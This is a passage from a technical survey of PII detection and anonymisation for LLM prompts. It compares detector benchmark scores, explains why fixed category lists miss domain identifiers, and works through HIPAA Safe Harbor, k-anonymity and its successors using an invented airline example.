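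Uppala's results on MultiCoNER, a general NER test, look far worse. F1 for people's names was 0.397 in English, 0.07 in Portuguese, 0.038 in Persian and 0.027 in Ukrainian. This may be partly because the test uses encyclopaedic text, in which many of the people are public figures. OpenAI designed the filter to mark private people, so it may have left some of these names unmarked as designed. That alone would not explain the large differences between languages. Still, Portuguese scored 0.933 on another test and 0.07 on this one, which shows that the choice of text can matter more than the language.

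### Why one model scores both 0.97 and 0.587

OpenAI's headline result for Privacy Filter is an F1 of 96%, or 97% after corrections to the test data. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, measured 0.587 with the same model. Other tests fall in between:

| F1 | Test data | Unit of scoring |
|---|---|---|
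| 0.974 | PII-Masking-300k, corrected | Tokens |
| 0.960 | PII-Masking-300k, lightly cleaned | Tokens |
| 0.926 | PII-Masking-300k, lightly cleaned | Whole spans |
| 0.855 | 2,000 examples from PII-Masking-300k, tested by Uppala | Exact spans |
| 0.587 | 100 artificial forms, tested by Sadani and Kumar | Not stated |

PII-Masking-300k is a large artificial dataset in six languages, made by the group AI4Privacy.

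A detector's score can vary widely depending on how partial matches are counted. If a detector marks only "Brandt" in "Ngozi Brandt", scoring by tokens gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so F1 is 0.67. F1 is 1 if any overlap counts and 0 if only an exact span counts. Vats and colleagues scored the same Privacy Filter output at 0.512 when partial overlaps counted and 0.171 when they did not.

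Some mismatches have no effect on privacy. Sadani and Kumar noticed that the filter sometimes includes the space before an item in its span. An exact comparison would count that as both a miss and a false detection, even though masking would hide the whole item.

OpenAI's test had more detailed categories than Privacy Filter, so OpenAI combined them. Passport, tax, driving-licence and bank account numbers all became account numbers, and confusing one with another no longer counted as an error. This makes sense for masking, which hides the value in either case. OpenAI also left out any category with no equivalent in Privacy Filter. The high score therefore accounts for mentions the model missed within its own categories, but not for personal information in categories it lacks.

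Some of the filter's apparent false detections were real personal information that the test dataset had not labeled. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.4, review these cases, and excluded about 10,000 spans from the corrected score. This raised precision from 0.940 to 0.968 and left recall almost unchanged. Human reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with them all. For apparent misses, they agreed only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not correct the score for those.

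Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, found a different problem in a later AI4Privacy dataset. The dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. They used a language model to relabel the data under stricter written definitions. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the examples marked positive by either set of labels were positive only in the original set.

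The new labels are also open to dispute. Hsu and Berlin gave samples of the disagreements to two other language models, whose judgments matched the new labels only about 70% of the time. The choice of labels affected the ranking of detectors. Hsu and Berlin's own model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their labels and in 9 of 14 under the originals.

Sadani and Kumar's 100 documents imitate forms such as payslips, invoices and bank statements from six countries. Non-English addresses were the largest source of misses, and dates caused 44.5% of the false detections. Forms contain many dates that identify nobody, such as the end of a pay period. The date category in OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to cover only dates that identify a private person, but the masked text in the company's announcement hides the date of a product launch.

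The F1 of 0.587 is also lower than 0.623, the harmonic mean of the reported precision (0.619) and recall (0.627). Sadani and Kumar probably calculated F1 for each document and then took the average. Their leakage figure is more useful to a sender. On 100 documents from the same generator, 24.9% of the sensitive values were still readable in full after masking and would have reached the provider. That is less than the 37% implied by a recall of 0.627, perhaps because some values counted as missed were partly masked.

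A company can narrow the gap by training the model on its own labelled text. OpenAI demonstrated this with SPY, an artificial set of medical and legal questions on which Privacy Filter initially had an F1 of 0.545. Training on 1% of the available examples raised the F1 to 0.879, and training on 10% raised it to 0.962. But SPY labels only information about the person asking the question, so a detector loses precision when it correctly finds someone else's name. Some of Privacy Filter's improvement must therefore have come from learning to leave other people's details unmasked. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a study of another family of detectors, reports only recall on SPY because of this labelling.

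## Fixed category lists, user-defined categories and domain identifiers

A detector can miss a phone number because of odd spacing or a missing clue, and a better pattern or more training may fix that. Items that no category describes are a harder problem. The argument that rules will always miss some of them has three premises:

1. A rule-based detector masks only what its list of categories describes.
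2. Somebody fixes the list before the user writes the prompt.
3. What counts as sensitive depends on the user, the task and the context.

Therefore, whatever the list, some prompt will contain a sensitive item outside it.

This conclusion still allows any one item to be covered by some list. The airline can add "Project Heron" to its own list as soon as somebody thinks of it. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the list leaves something out. A rule that masked every word would fit all three premises and miss nothing, but it would leave the model no prompt to answer.

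### Testing the premises on one prompt

The first premise holds for most of the airline employee's prompt. Neither Presidio nor Privacy Filter has a category for codenames or medical treatments, and the booking code fits Privacy Filter's account-number category only if that category is read broadly. A detector can still mask an unlisted item by accident. An NER model might label "Project Heron" as a company, or "Heron" as an animal if it has that category. The airline can't rely on such mistakes, because the same model may leave the codename unmarked in the next sentence.

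The other two premises apply differently to each item:

| Item | Who could have listed it in advance? | When would it be harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Heron | Only the airline, once it had chosen the name | After the airline announces the project |
| QK7T2M | The airline, which knows the format of its codes | Perhaps long after the flight, when it no longer opens a booking |
| chemotherapy | Any software vendor | In a general question, such as how chemotherapy works |

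Only the codename fully illustrates the argument, because no outsider could have listed it. A vendor's list misses the booking code, but the airline's own list might include it. Chemotherapy goes unmasked because the vendors left health out of their lists, and they could add it. But a health category would also cover a student's question about how chemotherapy works, because it would match the word whether or not it describes a patient.

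Ganesh and colleagues illustrate the third premise with invented users. Avery, who is training for a marathon and worries that a leaked or sold chat history will lead to targeted advertising, would need a list that covers diet and exercise. Sasha, who summarises confidential documents at work, would need one that covers business plans. Yet all eleven public tools and more than three-quarters of the 31 research proposals that Ganesh and colleagues examined were for general chatbot use.

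Real conversations also contain sensitive details that ordinary PII categories capture poorly, such as sexual preferences and drug use, according to *What should AI forget?* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should keep in memory. Laws also differ on which data they specially protect. *PrivacySkills* (2026), a study of privacy guidance for AI agents, combined the specially protected categories in the laws of the EU, California, Brazil and China. All four specially protect health and biometric data, but only some do the same for financial accounts, precise location, the content of messages or account credentials. None lists habits and routines, so the researchers added that category.

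### Where the lists come from

A longer list of categories does not help much if it was made for another purpose. Many NER categories come from research on news. CoNLL-2003, a widely used collection of English and German newswire, has four: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous. OntoNotes 5.0, used to train spaCy's large English model, has 18, and Few-NERD has 66. *PIIBench* points out that research collections like these include categories such as animals, food and vehicles but omit passwords, financial identifiers and government numbers.

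Presidio's list was made for privacy, but it also has gaps. On its page about Presidio's concepts, Microsoft defines an entity as a span that can directly identify an individual, which excludes the codename and the chemotherapy. The list goes beyond this definition by including dates and a category for nationality, religious and political groups. Presidio can therefore mask a passenger's religion but not her cancer treatment.

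US health law has one of the best-known lists. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals and insurers share patients' information, but the restrictions end once the information no longer identifies anyone. One way to meet this standard, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. HHS, the US health department, gives the full list in its guidance, which comes to this when grouped by subject:

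| Subject | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| People and places | Names; areas smaller than a state, though the first three digits of a postal code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover |
| Dates | All parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89 |
| Contact details | Phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Personal numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
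| Equipment | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers |
| Internet | Web addresses; IP addresses |
| Physical features | Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints; full-face photographs |
| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

Programmers can write patterns or train models for most of these, but not for the last one, because a text rarely shows whether a characteristic is unique. Deciding whether "paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø" identifies someone requires knowing how many such doctors there are. Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a person, which a detector cannot check.

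HIPAA does not normally apply to an airline, but its list is a useful test of the employee's prompt. Someone following the list would remove the passenger's name, the city and probably the date under the specific items. The catch-all would cover the booking code and possibly the description of her as the only paediatric cardiologist in Tromsø. "Chemotherapy" would stay, because Safe Harbor is meant to separate health information from identities so that others can use it. The codename would also stay because it does not identify a person.

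In its guidance, HHS also warns that acronyms known to only a few employees, a type of domain identifier, can lead the people removing identifiers to redact too much or too little. The rule allows an organisation to replace an identity with a code if the code is not derived from information about the person and the organisation keeps the means of reversing it private. A placeholder such as PERSON_1 would appear to qualify if the lookup table stays with the sender, but one made from the passenger's initials would not.

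In the "Static Label Policy" section of Privacy Filter's model card, OpenAI acknowledges the limits of a fixed category list. The filter detects only spans that fit the categories and definitions it learned in training. A company cannot change the policy while the model is running and has to retrain it. By design, the filter also tends to keep context that is not strongly linked to a person. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss domain-specific identifiers and credentials in project-specific formats.

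### Recall on the most sensitive items

In REDACT, the 25-language test that exposed Presidio's trouble with shortened items, Vats and colleagues divided the 51 types of information into three tiers:

- **High:** religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, medical information, allergies, crime and date of birth.
- **Medium:** names, phone numbers, account numbers and other direct identifiers.
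- **Low:** cities, job titles and other details that identify someone only in combination.

Most of the high tier comes from the "special categories" that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects most strictly. The detectors differed most on this tier:

| Detector | Recall, high tier | F1, all types |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.07 | 0.195 |
| GLiNER | 0.42 | 0.320 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.57 | 0.512 |
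| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.636 |

GLiNER is a named-entity recognition (NER) model that accepts new category names at run time. Presidio found 23% of low-tier items and 7% of high-tier ones, while the other four detectors had their best recall on the high tier.

Presidio's category list probably explains most of its result. The list has no category for medical information, allergies, crimes, sexual orientation or union membership, so changing the threshold or adding context words could not help Presidio detect them. The score may still understate what Presidio would mask, because its single category for nationality, religion and politics covers several of REDACT's types, and a detection counted only if the type was right. Privacy Filter's score may be too high. Vats and colleagues caution that much of its high-tier recall came from its broad account-number label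 and that it detected categories such as religion poorly.

The language models also worked from a list, but theirs arrived with the request, in instructions that explained which types belong to the GDPR's special categories. Presidio used the list that came with the software. The models may also have benefited from the artificial text, which often states sensitive facts in distinctive words, such as "Religion: Catholic", whereas someone writing to a chatbot may only hint at them. Vats and colleagues therefore limit the finding to this test and these detectors.

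Presidio missed almost all shortened items and found only 7% of those labelled "obfuscated" in the test. Missing some obfuscated items reveals nothing, because they are markers such as "[NAME]", where somebody has already removed the value. But others are text that a scanner has misread, which a person might still be able to make out.

Deciding how sensitive an item is proved difficult for people too. Two annotators checked 510 items using written rules, and their agreement on the tier was 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.25:

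kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. The annotators probably approved most of the existing labels and rarely objected to the same ones. Even if a company writes down what counts as highly sensitive, its staff may therefore apply the rule in different ways.

### How label mapping can understate a tool

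Before scoring a detector, an evaluator usually has to translate its labels into those of the test. Suppose that a detector marks three items in the airline prompt and the evaluator compares the labels literally:

| Item | Detector's label | Test's label | Correct? | Masked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngozi Brandt | PERSON | NAME | No | Yes |
| QK7T2M | ACCOUNT_NUMBER | BOOKING_REFERENCE | No | Yes |
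| Tromsø | LOCATION | LOCATION | Yes | Yes |

Recall on these items is 1/3, although masking would hide all three. If the evaluator treats PERSON and NAME as equivalent, recall rises to 2/3 without any change to the detector.

Such mismatches affect *PIIBench*, Pritesh Jha's merged test. (Two other tests are named PII-Bench, one that Shen and colleagues published in 2025 and a Russian-language one that came out with *GLiNER Guard*.) Jha scored eight systems on 3,383 items and required both the exact span and the exact type. The most frequent type was "financial entity", with 873 items, and both Presidio and spaCy had an F1 of zero on it.

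The financial entities come from tags in company filings, such as revenue and total assets. A tool for masking personal information should normally leave them alone, so this zero is not a privacy failure. Even the model trained on these filings had a recall of 0.021 on the whole test, or about 72 items, so it found at most 8% of the financial entities.

Leaving out the financial entities would not fully explain the low scores. A detector that found everything else without a single false detection would still have a recall of 74% and an F1 of 0.85, far above Presidio's 0.139, which was the best of the eight. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the way Jha combined the datasets:

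- The person category includes gender, age, height and eye colour. A detector that finds every name but leaves "brown eyes" unmarked therefore misses a "person".
- The test has separate categories for PERSON and NAME, and for ORG and COMPANY. A detector with only one label for people cannot get both of the first pair right if the evaluator maps that label to a single category.
- Jha describes IP addresses and international bank account numbers as not covered by Presidio, but Microsoft lists both among the types that Presidio supports.

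Presidio's scores on simple formats also suggest a scoring problem. In PIIBench, its F1 was 0.128 for email addresses and 0.020 for Social Security numbers. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026), a study of software that replaces personal details with invented ones, reports 0.998 and 0.992 for Presidio on the same two types. Jathanna's texts were easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference for such regular formats.

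A test can also overstate a detector's accuracy by using the detector's own list of types. Jathanna's SurrogateShield combines patterns with two NER models to detect 22 types. Jathanna tested the detector on 1,124 queries that Claude Sonnet generated from instructions specifying which types to include. The detector's F1 was 98.9%, but Jathanna had chosen its confidence thresholds on the same queries and notes that this may have made the result too optimistic. On the 11 types that Presidio also covers, Presidio scored 89.1%. SurrogateShield found another 553 items of types that Jathanna considers outside Presidio's scope, including 197 addresses and 206 organisations. Fixed lists can thus work very well when a test includes only the types on them, but neither list covers codenames.

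### Domain identifiers in customer-service chats

In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) tested detectors on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations between people. The conversations contain invented personal information, labelled as one of eight types: names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, account IDs, order IDs, street addresses and postal codes. Recall was 0.56 for Presidio and 0.65 for Google's Data Loss Prevention service.

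Label mapping cannot explain these misses, because Albanese and colleagues counted how many sensitive values remained in the text. About 44% remained after Presidio and 35% after Google's service. The researchers do not give recall for each kind of value, so it is unclear how many of the remaining values were domain identifiers. But Presidio's default list has no category for usernames, account IDs as such, or order IDs, so a company using it for customer service would probably have to add all three.

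*BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a study of a masking tool for AI agents, found a similar order of difficulty. Names, contact details and account references were easiest to detect, medical details and addresses were harder, and confidential information that depends on context was hardest. The study reports only this order because its figures for each category date from before the test was reconstructed. This is some evidence that organisation-specific information is harder to detect, but it doesn't show how much harder.

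### Ways to extend the list

There are four main replies to the argument from fixed lists. Each extends what a detector can cover, but someone still has to know something in advance:

| Reply | What it adds | What someone must still know |
|---|---|---|
| Custom recognisers | Codes with a known format, and listed names | The format or the exact name |
| Fine-tuning | New categories, or new limits for old ones | The category, with labelled examples of it |
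| Labels supplied at run time | New categories without more training | A name or description for the category |
| Masking every noun phrase | Names, codes and things that nobody listed | Which nouns the model needs, and which other words are sensitive |

**Custom recognisers.** A custom pattern can cover the airline's booking codes, and a deny list can cover Project Heron, though the list has the problems with false matches and misspellings described earlier. The airline could also connect the deny list to its register of projects, so that each new codename is masked as soon as someone registers it. The list would still miss a team's nickname for a project. Custom recognisers work best for the booking codes, because one pattern covers every code the airline will issue in that format.

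Some tools let users define their own categories. Yuan and colleagues chose a different set of categories for each of their tests, including one for internal user and account IDs, and added an "other" category that users can define. *PromptPET* (2026), a study of a tool that disguises prompts to limit what a provider can learn about the user, similarly starts from a "sensitive taxonomy" that sets out what to protect. In both cases, the user has to recognise that something is sensitive before the software can look for it, so an employee who does not know that Project Heron is secret will not add a category for it.

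Fine-tuning can teach an NER model from examples. If the airline labelled codenames in old documents, the model might learn that the words after "Project" are often sensitive and detect a codename that is not on any deny list. It would have more difficulty classifying "Heron" in "Heron is late again", where the word could refer to a person, a ship or a supplier.

OpenAI demonstrated fine-tuning on the SPY dataset, whose labels all correspond to categories that Privacy Filter already has. The model learned which names and numbers to mark, including some unfamiliar kinds of account number, but the demonstration did not test whether it could learn a new category. OpenAI has also tuned a version for its own use that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. This shows that the label set can change, but OpenAI gives no scores for that version. Each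 later change of policy would require more labelled examples and training.

**Labels supplied at run time.** GLiNER avoids retraining by treating the category names as part of the input. To search the employee's prompt, the airline could supply the labels "booking reference" and "internal project name". The model then works in four steps:

1. It converts each label into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the label's meaning.
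2. It converts each candidate span of text into a vector of the same kind.
3. It scores how well each span matches each label.
4. It keeps the matches above a threshold and resolves any overlaps.

The eight tokens of the employee's first sentence form 8 × 9 / 2 = 36 possible spans, so two labels require at most 72 scores. A third label adds at most 36 more. Privacy Filter cannot accept an extra label this way because its last layer has exactly 33 outputs for each token.

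*GLiNER Guard* compares two ways of processing the labels. One version reads the text and labels together, so the model can relate them closely but must process the labels again for every prompt. The other processes them separately, so a company with a stable list can store the label vectors and reuse them. The second version would suit a service whose business customers each have their own list.

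Run-time labels do not guarantee good detection. GLiNER's recall of 0.42 on REDACT's high tier was six times Presidio's, but it still missed more than half of the items. GLiNER Guard uses rules for phone numbers, card numbers and tax identifiers, and its model mainly for names and addresses. Before post-processing, the F1 for addresses was close to zero for every model in the GLiNER Guard comparison, largely because the models marked the street and city separately while the test expected one span. Merging the pieces raised the best score to 0.687.

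The airline still has to think of the label. "Internal project name" might catch Project Heron, but it would not cover an unannounced route or the name of a company the airline hopes to buy. A language model given a written policy can work from fuller descriptions, but someone has to write them.

**Masking every noun phrase.** A company could give up on sensitive categories altogether and mask every name, number and thing. The employee's prompt would become:

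> Reply to ITEM_1, ITEM_2. She is ITEM_3 and must move ITEM_4 because of ITEM_5. Do not mention ITEM_6.

This hides all seven sensitive spans, and even the word "only", without anyone having listed the codename. But the prompt no longer shows that ITEM_4 is a flight or that ITEM_5 is a medical treatment, so the model can't explain how to rebook or choose a sympathetic tone. To restore that information, the airline would need another list, this time of nouns that are safe to leave in.

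Albanese and colleagues told two language models running on local computers to replace nouns and numbers with realistic alternatives, and gave examples that included names, usernames and codenames. Recall was 0.99 for both models. The topics of the conversations barely changed, which suggests that the models left most ordinary nouns alone despite the instruction. Much of the success may therefore have come from the models picking out the nouns that mattered, which a simple rule that masks every noun can't do.

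Another method in the same study deleted every word to which a language model assigned a low probability in its context. It also needed no list of categories, and its recall was 0.98. But when GPT-3.5 used the resulting text to answer questions that depended on names and similar details, its accuracy was only 0.26. Its accuracy was 0.96 when the better of the two local models supplied realistic replacements and the researchers reversed them before scoring. These accuracy figures come from only 50 conversations.

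Even a perfect noun-phrase rule would leave some sensitive information readable, because the words people want to hide are not always in noun phrases. In "She is pregnant", the sensitive word is an adjective, and in "He relapsed", it is a verb.

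## k-anonymity: a property of tables applied to free text

Patterns and NER models mark individual spans, whereas k-anonymity concerns combinations of details. It was designed for tables in which each row describes one person, such as patient records a hospital shares with researchers.

Removing the names from a table of personal records does not make it anonymous. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) describes a city's voter list that cost twenty dollars and included the birth dates of 54,805 voters. Of these voters, 12% had a birth date that no one else on the list shared, and 69% had a unique combination of birth date and five-digit postcode. Anyone with the list and a set of nameless medical records could match the two on these columns and find out whose records they were.

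*k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes a Massachusetts agency that released health records of about 135,000 state employees and their families, believing the records to be anonymous. They included those of the governor, William Weld. Six people on the Cambridge voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of those three in his postcode.

### The definition

Sweeney defines a table as k-anonymous if each combination of values in its indirect identifiers occurs in at least k rows. This assumes that the table's owner has removed the direct identifiers and that no two rows describe the same person. In a 5-anonymous table, someone who knows only a person's age and postcode will find at least five matching rows and has at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right one.

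Samarati and Sweeney distinguish k-anonymity from its aim, which is that every released combination of values should fit at least k people in the outside world. A hospital can't count those people because it doesn't know what is in everyone else's records, but it can count its own rows. If k rows about k different people share a combination, at least k people in the world fit it, provided the hospital has included every column that outsiders could use for matching.

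The two researchers leave the choice of k to the data holder. RAT-Bench, a test of software that anonymises text, uses a threshold of 5. The method is still part of official guidance for tables. ASEAN (2025), the association of Southeast Asian states, covers it in an annex to its guide to anonymising data.

### A table of six passengers

Suppose the airline wants to give a researcher a table of six passengers who changed their flights for medical reasons. It has removed the names from these invented records:

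| Row | Age | Postcode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 9008 | Chemotherapy |
| 2 | 36 | 9011 | Chemotherapy |
| 3 | 38 | 9016 | Chemotherapy |
| 4 | 51 | 5003 | Broken leg |
| 5 | 55 | 5007 | Heart surgery |
| 6 | 58 | 5009 | Cataract surgery |

Age and postcode are the indirect identifiers. The reason is the sensitive value, which the researcher needs. No two rows have the same age and postcode, so k is 1. The airline can raise it by generalisation, which replaces exact values with broader ones:

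1. It hides the last digit of each postcode. The ages still differ, so k stays at 1.
2. It replaces each age with a decade. Rows 4 to 6 now match (50–59, 500\*), as do rows 2 and 3 (30–39, 901\*). Row 1 is alone at 900\*, so k is still 1.
3. It hides another digit of each postcode. Rows 1 to 3 now match as well, and k is 3.

| Rows | Age | Postcode | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 30–39 | 90\*\* | Chemotherapy, chemotherapy, chemotherapy |
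| 4–6 | 50–59 | 50\*\* | Broken leg, heart surgery, cataract surgery |

The third step also made rows 4 to 6 less precise, although they already matched, because Samarati and Sweeney's method generalises a whole column at once. The method also uses suppression, which removes data. If the airline had deleted row 1 after the second step, it could have kept the more precise postcodes, but k would have been only 2.

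The finished table still reveals a diagnosis. Someone who knows that a 36-year-old colleague from postcode 9011 is in the table can't tell which of the first three rows is hers, but all three list chemotherapy as the reason. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity*.

They also estimate how common the problem could be in a table of 60,000 people in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to age or postcode. The chance that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore reveal the diagnosis of every member, affecting about 740 people.

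Background knowledge can also expose someone in a mixed group. If a neighbour has seen one of the passengers in rows 4 to 6 out running, the neighbour can rule out the broken leg as that passenger's reason, which leaves two possible reasons.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues' remedy, **ℓ-diversity**, requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values. In the simplest version, these are just ℓ different values, so the second group of passengers passes for ℓ = 3 and the first fails even for ℓ = 2. But a group of ten with eight chemotherapy patients and one person for each of two other reasons would also pass for ℓ = 3, although chemotherapy would be a good guess for anyone in it. A stricter version requires the group's entropy, −Σ p log p, to be at least log ℓ, where p is the share of the group with each value. The group of ten has an entropy of 0.64, using natural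 logarithms, and fails even for ℓ = 2, which requires 0.69.

**t-closeness** requires the distribution of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) illustrates the reason with a virus test that is positive for 1% of people. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as possible, yet anyone known to be in it appears to have a 50% chance of being infected. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each value's share of the group and its share of the table. Chemotherapy accounts for half of the passenger table and all of the first group, while the other three reasons fall from a sixth each to zero, so the distance is (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 2 = 0.5. The researchers prefer a measure that also considers how similar the values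 are, because a group with a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach problem.

### The cost of many columns

The passenger table needed only modest changes because it had two indirect identifiers. Each extra column divides people into smaller groups. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated the effect under generous assumptions. Suppose every column is generalised so far that it only divides people into two equal halves, such as older and younger, and that the columns are independent of each other. With d columns there are 2ᵈ combinations. Aggarwal's formula gives these results for a table of six billion people, roughly the world's population at the time:

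| Columns | Average people per combination | Chance that a combination with anyone in it has at least two people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 179 | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 5.6 | 98% |
| 33 | 0.7 | 31% |
| 35 | 0.17 | 8% |

For a table of 300 million people, roughly the US population, the chance falls to 13% at 30 columns. These figures are for a single combination at k = 2, the weakest useful level, but every combination that occurs in a k-anonymous table must contain at least k people. Real columns are often related, so some combinations contain more people, but Aggarwal found that a very large fraction of records still failed. The owner of a table with many indirect identifiers has to suppress most of the data or accept less anonymity.

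Aggarwal also questions the idea that only a few columns matter. An indirect identifier can be anything that some person or group knows, such as what an employer knows about its staff, even if it is not in a public list. This is a particular problem for free text, because a long account of somebody's illness or legal dispute can contain dozens of such details.

### What one prompt lacks

Applying k-anonymity requires a set of records with fixed columns, indirect identifiers chosen in advance, and access to every record. The airline employee's prompt about Ngozi Brandt meets none of these conditions.

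A single prompt is at best a table with one row. Its combination of values occurs only once, so k is 1 however vague the values are. Even "a person in Europe" would fail for k = 2. The airline could pool its employees' prompts to get more rows, but it would have to work out which prompts concern the same passenger, because ten prompts about Brandt would otherwise look like a group of ten people.

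Pooled prompts would still not share a set of columns. This prompt mentions an occupation, a city, a date and a treatment, while the next might mention a wheelchair and a lost dog. If the airline made a column for every kind of detail, most cells would be empty, and the table would soon have as many columns as Aggarwal's examples. The airline would also have to decide whether "chemotherapy" in one prompt matches "cancer treatment" in another.

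Choosing the indirect identifiers is difficult even for tables. Samarati and Sweeney assume that the data holder can recognise them, but concede that a wrong choice leaves people easier to identify than intended. Because the holder cannot always know what each recipient knows, Samarati and Sweeney rely on policies, laws and contracts to cover the remaining risk. Bettini, Wang and Jajodia (2006) write in *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited* that the definition of "quasi-identifier", the usual term for an indirect identifier, "remains mostly informal" and that different authors interpret it differently.

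The date of Brandt's flight is little help in identifying her unless someone has a passenger list. Her treatment is even harder to classify. In a table, it would normally be the sensitive value, which k-anonymity leaves readable so that researchers can use it. But a colleague who knows which cardiologist is having chemotherapy could use it to identify her. Sánchez and Batet (2014), in *C-sanitized*, note that confidential details in any document can also identify people, and that any combination of terms may do so.

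Finally, nobody on the sender's side normally sees all the records. Masking software on an employee's computer processes only that person's prompts. The provider sees far more, but the airline is trying to hide the information from the provider. The airline could collect every employee's prompts on a central server, but that server would be a valuable target for intruders. It would also have to hold Brandt's prompt until similar ones arrived, and she needs an answer before her flight.

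Some of the prompt can still be generalised by hand, with placeholders for the rest:

> Reply to PERSON_1, booking BOOKING_1. She is a doctor in Tromsø and must move her March flight because of medical treatment. Do not mention PROJECT_1.

This wording fits more people than the original and keeps more of the meaning than OCCUPATION_1 or HEALTH_1 would. But a program that just replaced words would have written "the only doctor in Tromsø", which is false. To avoid the error, it would have to detect that a broader occupation makes "only" wrong.

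Generalisation doesn't work for the booking code. Shortening QK7T2M to QK7\*\*\* would create a group of 36³ = 46,656 possible codes, but a reservation system couldn't use the shortened code to find the booking to change. A placeholder is better because it hides the whole code, which can then be restored from the lookup table. K-anonymity is meant for data from which direct identifiers have already been removed, so it doesn't cover values like this one.

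### Versions for collections of text

Researchers have adapted the idea to data without fixed columns. Sánchez and Batet describe four of these adaptations, three of which look for groups within a collection:

| Version | What it requires |
|---|---|
| K-confusability | Each sensitive term is indistinguishable from at least K − 1 others in the collection |
| K-safety | The same, and the words that usually appear with the term must not distinguish it either |
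| kᵐ-anonymity | An attacker who knows up to m items from a person's list still finds at least k matching lists |
| t-plausibility | At least t different originals could have produced the generalised document |

For K-confusability with K = 3, the airline might replace "Tromsø", "Bergen" and "Bodø" with "a Norwegian city" throughout a collection of emails. K-safety would also require changes to nearby words such as "Arctic", which could reveal the city. Both versions need a large and fairly uniform collection, because unrelated terms match only when replaced with something very general. Neither can process a document on its own. Both also work only on sensitive terms that have already been found, so if a detector misses "Project Heron", the name would stay readable here too.

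The third version, kᵐ-anonymity, was designed for lists of items, such as one person's web searches. It treats any item as a possible indirect identifier, so nobody has to choose them in advance, but it must assume that the attacker knows at most m items. An attacker who knows more may still find a unique match. With m = 2, the airline would have to protect each of the four indirect identifiers in Brandt's prompt and all six pairs, including "paediatric cardiologist" with "Tromsø". A list of 30 items has 435 pairs, and raising m to 3 would add 4,060 triples.

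Only t-plausibility works on a single document. The software replaces sensitive terms with more general ones, then uses a knowledge base to count the specific texts that would fit the result. If the knowledge base lists 50 kinds of doctor and 100 Norwegian towns, "a doctor in a Norwegian town" has 5,000 possible originals. But many of these texts may describe nobody, such as one about a neurosurgeon in a fishing village. Sánchez and Batet also object that the method considers each term separately, so it misses combinations that reveal a secret, such as a set of symptoms and a medical procedure that together point to one disease.

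Their own method, C-sanitized, also handles single documents. The user states what is sensitive and how much a text may reveal about it, and the software looks for other terms that would disclose it, alone or together. This could catch "oncology ward", but only if the user has listed cancer as sensitive.

### Estimating how many people fit a text

More recent studies replace the missing table with population statistics. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents BRANCH, a method that uses a language model to estimate how many people in the world match the details in a text. This estimate is closer to Sweeney's k-map, which counts matching people in the outside world, than to k-anonymity, which counts matching rows. Sweeney considered it extremely difficult for a data holder to count matching people directly.

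BRANCH starts with a list of the personal details in the text and works in four steps:

1. A language model selects the details that statistics could plausibly cover, puts them in order and decides which earlier details affect each one.
2. It turns each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers.
3. It answers the questions from what it learned in training, and simplifies any that it has little confidence in answering.
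4. A program multiplies the answers.

If n is the population and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three details, the estimate is

k = n × P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂)

The following calculation applies this to the original airline prompt, with invented figures:

| Detail | Share of those remaining | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Tromsø | – | 80,000 |
| Is a doctor | 1 in 800 | 100 |
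| Is a paediatric cardiologist | 1 in 25 | 4 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| Is having chemotherapy | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |

An expected value of 0.02 means that a group like this would usually contain nobody. Since Brandt exists, she is almost certainly the only match, and k is effectively 1. The generalised version describes her as a doctor having medical treatment. If one in five of the 50 women doctors in Tromsø is having some kind of treatment, about ten people fit. Neither estimate includes the flight date, because there are no population statistics for it. A passenger list would narrow the group further.

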